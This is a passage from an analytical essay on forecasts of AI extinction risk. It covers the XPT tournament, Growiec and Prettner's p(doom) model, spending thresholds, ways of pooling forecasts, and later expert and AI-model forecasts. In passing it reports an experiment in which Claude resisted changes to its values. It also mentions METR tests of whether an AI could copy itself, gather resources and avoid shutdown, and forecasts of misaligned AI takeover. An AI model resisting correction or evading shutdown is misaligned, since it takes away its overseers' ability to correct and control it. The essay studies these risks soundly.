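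Extinction changes the answer because the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of Clancy's model, the experts' figures imply that anyone who values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want science to speed up. On the superforecasters' figures, they would have to value the future enormously more to reach that conclusion. So it matters a great deal which group is right when a precaution would mean giving up something as valuable as faster science.

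The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, apply a similar analysis to AI. They divide the probability of disaster, or p(doom), into four parts. The first, p₁, is the chance that people build AI able to do all economically valuable work. If they do, p₂ is the chance that it takes over the important decisions, and p₃ is the chance that its goals then conflict with human welfare. If its goals are good at first, p₄ is the chance that nobody can correct them when they later go wrong. This gives

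p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner's superforecaster case sets p₁ at 0.2 and the other three probabilities at 0.1, which gives 0.002 + 0.0018 = 0.0038, or 0.38%. They chose these inputs to match the XPT median and warn readers not to attribute them to the superforecasters. Still, p₁ is plausible, since the superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 in FRI's survey after the tournament.

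Growiec and Prettner ask how much a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to remove the existential risk from AI, without trying to estimate p(doom) themselves. They conclude that the planner would pay a lot even if the risk were low. If nobody could remove the risk entirely, the planner might prefer not to build the technology. The XPT's 0.38% is only one of their nine illustrative cases, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the tournament.

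It depends much more on how they value wealth. In their preferred version, each increase in consumption is worth less than the one before, and the total value has a ceiling. One of their settings gives a value of 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence. At 100 times subsistence the value is 0.99, and unlimited wealth could only raise it to 1. In a simplified choice, the planner can stay at that level forever or take a gamble that ends in either unlimited wealth or extinction. The planner should refuse the gamble if the chance of extinction is above 1%, which means accepting it at the superforecasters' 0.38% and refusing it at the experts' 3%. At 1,000 times subsistence, the limit would be 0.1%, and the planner would refuse at both. But at any of these probabilities, the planner would pay something to make the gamble safer.

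### Why a probability can't set a budget

An official who accepts the 0.38% estimate also needs to know how much a given sum would reduce the risk before deciding how much to spend. If a programme costs $1 billion and a life is worth $7 million, wherever the person lives, the programme has to save 143 lives in expectation to be worth its cost. The table gives the share of the risk that it would have to remove, without discounting.

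| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 240 million | 0.00006% |
| 0.38% | 30 million | 0.0005% |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 1.8% |

If the risk is 0.38%, the programme would only have to remove about one part in 200,000 of it. But nobody has measured how any AI safety programme affects the chance of extinction, and some programmes might increase it, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe restrictions on AI would. The argument from 0.38% also depends on an estimate of the programme's effect, which is at least as hard to justify as the estimate of the risk.

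The blog post's author says that the high values justify spending only if there are good enough ways to reduce the risk. One commenter believed that somebody could cut the risk by 1% for less than $1 trillion, but was less sure about doing it for $1 billion. The commenter had never seen a calculation like this used to justify an actual grant.

A critic of *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* went further, arguing that safety research can't reduce the risk at all, because nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist yet. That is too strong, because researchers can already study some of the problem. Growiec and Prettner cite an experiment in which Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, resisted changes to its values, which is one of the behaviours they worry about in more powerful systems. The experiment doesn't show how much a billion dollars of such research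 would lower the risk. The same critic thought that AI safety already had plenty of money, while Growiec and Prettner find "an alarming underinvestment". They disagree partly about the size of the risk and partly about how much spending can reduce it.

### Whether 0.38% is a minimum

The 0.38% figure is the median answer of the superforecasters, the more sceptical group, but the argument uses it as the lowest estimate anyone needs to consider. Many superforecasters answered far below it, and six answered exactly zero.

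How much these low answers matter depends on how one combines the forecasts. Suppose five people put the risk at 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.0001%. The mean is the sum of their answers divided by five, the median is the middle answer, and the geometric mean is the fifth root of the answers' product.

| Method | Combined forecast | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.2% | 178 million |
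| Median | 0.1% | 8 million |
| Geometric mean | 0.06% | 5 million |

For someone who thinks the five forecasters are equally likely to be right, the mean gives the correct number of expected deaths. But the mean comes almost entirely from the person who said 10%, and without that person it falls from 2.2% to 0.28%. The geometric mean is too sensitive to very low answers. If the lowest forecaster says zero instead of 0.0001%, the geometric mean becomes zero, while the mean stays at 2.2%. The median doesn't change in that case, but it ignores how far the other answers are from the middle, which matters when a few people think the danger is severe.

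The real forecasts show the same pattern. An analyst pooled both groups' answers, left out the zeros and converted the rest to annual risks. The mean was 0.12% a year, 22 times the geometric mean of 0.0055%, and the median was 0.013%.

The very low answers therefore don't refute the argument by themselves. A quarter of the superforecasters answered 1% or more, so their mean is almost certainly above 0.38%. But anyone who uses the mean relies on the forecasters who gave the highest answers, and critics trust those answers least.

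In a follow-up project described by Hadshar, a group chosen for their scepticism, mostly superforecasters, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, still just above 1 in 1,000. But a change of wording like the one that lowered the public's estimates might lower these estimates too. A thousandfold drop from 0.38% would cut the expected deaths from 30 million to 30,000.

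The figure could also be too low. The superforecasters gave a probability of 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A reader who trusts their judgment of the danger and is confident that AGI will arrive by then would use that estimate instead.

### The comparison with Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward justified the sacrifice. But his conclusion would be the same for any probability above zero, however arbitrary, and the argument works equally well for a god who rewards unbelievers. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same mistake in multiplying an ungrounded probability of extinction by an enormous loss.

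The objection is strongest against calculations that count trillions of possible future people, because even a one-in-a-billion risk can then outweigh almost anything else. Shulman and Thornley partly agree. They think the longtermist argument goes too far, because it implies that governments should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and democratic governments can't adopt such a policy. They propose that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, and fund projects aimed at the distant future only when people today are willing to pay for them. They expect this to reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy would.

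If only people alive today count, the stakes are large but finite, so the probability matters again. At one in a million, a $1 billion programme has to remove nearly 2% of the risk to be worth its cost, and many programmes might fail that test. The blog post includes a version of the argument for readers who don't take extinction seriously and care only about current lives. Using the superforecasters' median forecasts, a 1% cut in the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 would be worth $8.4 billion to the United States, or about $300 million a year.

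This answers the complaint about vast stakes, but the probability is still ungrounded. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the superforecasters' 0.38% is right and a 90% chance that the true figure is one in a million. The average is about 0.038%, so even with this much doubt, the programme that was worth $10.5 billion is still worth about $1 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly reply that the official made up the 10% as well, but an official who refuses to use any probability still has to decide whether to fund the programme.

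They object to states restricting people's freedom on the basis of contested beliefs. A research grant restricts people much less than a ban on releasing AI models, so by their own principle, doubtful numbers might be good enough to justify the grant. The superforecasters' 0.38% is therefore a much better argument for the grant than for the ban.

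## Whether later evidence shows whom to believe

After months of paid argument, the experts and superforecasters still disagreed almost as much as before. The tournament may have been a poor setting for argument, in which case a better debate might still show who was right. Or the two sides may have understood each other well enough and disagreed anyway.

### Why the debate changed so few minds

Many participants blamed the set-up. They had 59 questions to discuss, and FRI asked each of them to concentrate on at least 15 and look at more if they could. One superforecaster thought the discussion was mostly exhausted after a couple of weeks, though the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, and would rather have spent the time on a few central points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human level to far beyond it. Another participant recalled that only about a third of their group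 joined in at all. By the time experts and superforecasters met in mixed teams, they had been taking part for months and no longer had to post on the forum. 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Damien Laird, another participant, doubted that written comment threads suited such complex topics and kept wanting to set up calls.

People on each side also thought the other side didn't know enough about the subject. The superforecaster who wanted fewer questions found that many colleagues took recent AI progress for the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and couldn't get them to look more closely. The only exception was someone who didn't see how an AI could ever understand causes. The superforecaster pointed that person to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal reasoning, which persuaded them that the problem might be solvable, but they probably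 had other objections that never came up. A more sceptical participant complained that most of the people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially.

In the journal paper, Karger and colleagues suggest that the lack of movement may instead have come from participants looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, rather than weighing evidence methodically. Participants may have felt freer to do this on questions where no result would ever embarrass them. In support, the paper reports that the people most convinced of AI risk gave extreme forecasts only for distant dates and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

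The second finding suggests a bias. The first is weaker evidence of one, because someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI in the 2040s has no reason to give extreme forecasts for 2024. The sceptics also faced no embarrassing feedback on their forecasts for 2100, so the same explanation could apply to them.

### A second debate under better conditions

FRI tried again in April and May 2023, this time with 22 people discussing only AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were all domain experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project,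 and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small change was partly a response to outside events, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun giving to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which is evidence against the idea that they had misunderstood each other. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement either.

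The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their estimates by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

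This is less hopeless than it sounds, because the finding could still have changed the sceptics' estimate a lot. According to Karger, they gave it about a 1% chance, and would have raised their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if it happened. On those figures, their estimate would fall only to about 0.09% without the finding. The expected change is tiny because they thought the alarming result so unlikely.

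More of the disagreement seems to be about the longer run. The sceptics put the chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 at 90%, and the concerned group put it at 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. When FRI asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, their estimates were close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

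The sceptics' higher estimate over a thousand years only partly shows that they accept the danger and expect it later, because the second question also covered more outcomes. Their 0.12% for existential catastrophe before 2100 covers extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for a million years. Their 30% also covers AI halving the population through misaligned goals, or making people's lives miserable. If the 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, some 20 times the 0.12%. So the sceptics must have put most of the risk later than an even spread would, or thought the less extreme outcomes much more likely, or both.

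Rosenberg and colleagues also found a difference in outlook that went beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. It is hard to settle which starting point is better by debating AI. But each group said it would learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds by 2030, presumably because it trusted them to do so only for a good reason.

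FRI chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly. The study therefore gives good evidence about what divides firm sceptics from firm believers, but less about the typical XPT expert, whose estimate was much closer to the superforecasters'.

### Which short-run forecasts came true

Argument didn't settle which group to believe, but the tournament's shorter-run questions might. By mid-2025, 38 of them had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

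| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results are decent but not overwhelming evidence that the experts understood AI progress better than the superforecasters did. General improvement in language models lay behind all four, so they are closer to one surprise than to four, and on any single question the experts' probability was only two to four times the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would show that the experts' forecasts fit the outcomes about 65 times better.

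Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields, partly because the experts did worse on climate technology. Superforecasters expected clean hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and in climate technology this made their forecasts less accurate.

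Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. They can't help estimate the risk of extinction, because there is no trend to extend and a forecast of no change would be correct every year until extinction happened.

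Timing also matters, because evidence can disprove a forecast of slow progress within two years, decades before it could disprove one of enormous change by 2100. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. GPT-4 alone seems to have cost about $60 million. The experts' 25% chance of explosive economic growth this century has not been tested in this way.

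Both sides can therefore fairly cite the study. People who trust the experts can point to the AI questions, which are closest to the subject, while people who trust the superforecasters can reply that specialists were no more accurate overall and may be too quick to expect dramatic change. Neither side can use the result that bears most directly on extinction, which is that short-run accuracy did not correlate with long-run estimates of risk.

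Some good forecasters outside the XPT disagree with its superforecasters. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, put the chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. A takeover need not kill everyone, so this figure isn't comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, but the gap is too large to confidently attribute to the different definitions.

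### Whether faster progress means more risk

The superforecasters made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would judge AGI to exist by 2030, while the experts gave 9%. If the superforecasters underestimated the speed of progress, their 0.38% estimate may well be too low too.

The superforecasters' own answers suggest that a higher chance of AGI by 2070 should raise their risk estimates, up to a point. In FRI's survey after the tournament, their median risk estimate was 0.225%, rising to 1% if they assumed AGI by 2070, but they gave AGI by then only a 13% chance. Suppose one superforecaster held all three median views. The possibility of AGI by 2070 would account for 0.13 percentage points of the 0.225% (13% of 1%). If this person now thought AGI by 2070 was 80% likely and changed nothing else, their total would rise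 to about 0.8%. Being certain of AGI by 2070 would raise it only to 1%, which is well above the superforecasters' tournament median of 0.38% but a third of the AI experts' 3%.

The survey question was also ambiguous, because it asked for the probability of "human extinction" if AGI arrived but didn't specify that AI had to be the cause. The superforecasters' median answer was 1% and the AI experts' was 6%, the same as the medians that the superforecasters and the experts as a whole had given in the tournament for extinction from all causes. If respondents took the question literally, their answers may not show that AGI raised their estimates at all. Most of them probably had AI in mind, since the question began with it, but the published medians aren't enough to confirm this.

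The larger gap in the argument is that someone can be wrong about when AGI will arrive but right about what it will do. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, progress on benchmarks mainly raises p₁, the chance that people build such a system. It affects the other three probabilities much less, because they concern what the system does afterwards. Agreement on p₁ may therefore do little to settle disagreement about the overall risk. In the 2023 debate, both groups were about 90% sure of powerful AI by 2100, but their estimates of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160.

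Rapid progress could even reduce some people's worries. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the concerned group would become less worried if AI advanced for years without showing the abilities that METR looks for. How capable systems behave therefore matters as well as how soon they arrive.

### Forecasts since 2025

The underestimation continued after the XPT. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by several groups and by himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the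 median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

Todd's scorecard is informal, and he chose which forecasts to include. It also shows that most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Superforecasters have clearly been wrong about what AI can do, but their doubts about how quickly it would transform the economy have held up so far.

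Superforecasters have also changed their minds about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes an April and May 2026 survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a large group of specialists and skilled forecasters. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that could beat a strong professional at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The superforecasters' two medians together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047. Superforecasters in the XPT had given 13% by 2070, though for a somewhat different definition.

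Panel members also rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Among those who had answered nine months earlier, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between them. Events seem to have brought the two groups closer together, at least in their expectations about AI's importance, after the arguments in the XPT had failed to do so.

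The panel's most relevant question about danger closely matches the XPT's definition of catastrophe. In May and June 2026, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-related event in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The experts' medians were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The 2100 figure was 2% if AI progress is slow, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Respondents explained that faster progress leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt. This is better evidence that informed people connect speed with danger than the XPT's survey provides, because the outcome stays the same and only the speed changes.

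The published highlights report separate superforecaster and expert forecasts for a smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put the probability at 70%, and experts put it at 62%. So superforecasters do not give low probabilities to every kind of harm from AI.

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched a dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the dashboard, which takes the median forecast of four leading AI models. At launch, the median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

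| Forecasters | Date of forecast | AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | 12% |
| Panel experts | May–June 2026 | 5% |
| Panel experts, assuming slow progress | May–June 2026 | 2% |
| Panel experts, assuming rapid progress | May–June 2026 | 10% |
| AIRO's four models | September 2026 | 12.3% |

These figures measure nearly the same thing, though the questions differ somewhat in how directly AI must cause the deaths. They don't show a trend in opinion, because the fall from 12% to 5% among experts might reflect who was asked rather than experts becoming less worried. The panel includes economists, policy researchers and industry leaders as well as AI scientists, while the XPT's AI group was about 30 volunteers, and the XPT's experts had strong links to effective altruism.

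None of the new figures is for extinction, so they don't directly update the 0.38% or the 3%. In the XPT, the median for AI extinction was about 18% of the median for AI catastrophe among superforecasters, and 25% among AI experts. Applying those ratios to the panel's 5% would give an extinction risk of roughly 1%. This conversion is rough because the ratio of two medians can differ from the typical forecaster's own ratio, and the panel may see the link between catastrophe and extinction differently.

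### Whether good AI forecasters can settle the question

AI models have become very good at ordinary forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on FRI's benchmark. If forecasting skill is what counts, AIRO's 12.3% looks like a strong reason to side with the experts.

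But extinction by 2100 is not an ordinary question, and even among people, the XPT found no link between short-run accuracy and long-run estimates. Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI models' performance may weaken as questions become less ordinary. About a year earlier, FRI tested AI models on conditional questions (what will happen if something else happens first), and the models did significantly worse. Officials need answers to conditional questions, such as how much a new rule would reduce the risk.

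Forecasters have a worse record on AI progress itself. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, shortly before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution. An AI forecaster can therefore match the best humans on elections and wars and still underestimate AI progress as they do. Correcting for this would probably make the forecast dates for powerful AI earlier, but it would not show how dangerous that AI will be.

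AIRO's models may not be an independent source either. Each one searches the web and reads what it finds before giving a probability, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). They can presumably find the XPT's results and other published estimates, which could partly explain why their 12.3% is so close to the XPT experts' 12%. Even so, the four models' forecasts for a catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, though all four could search the same web.
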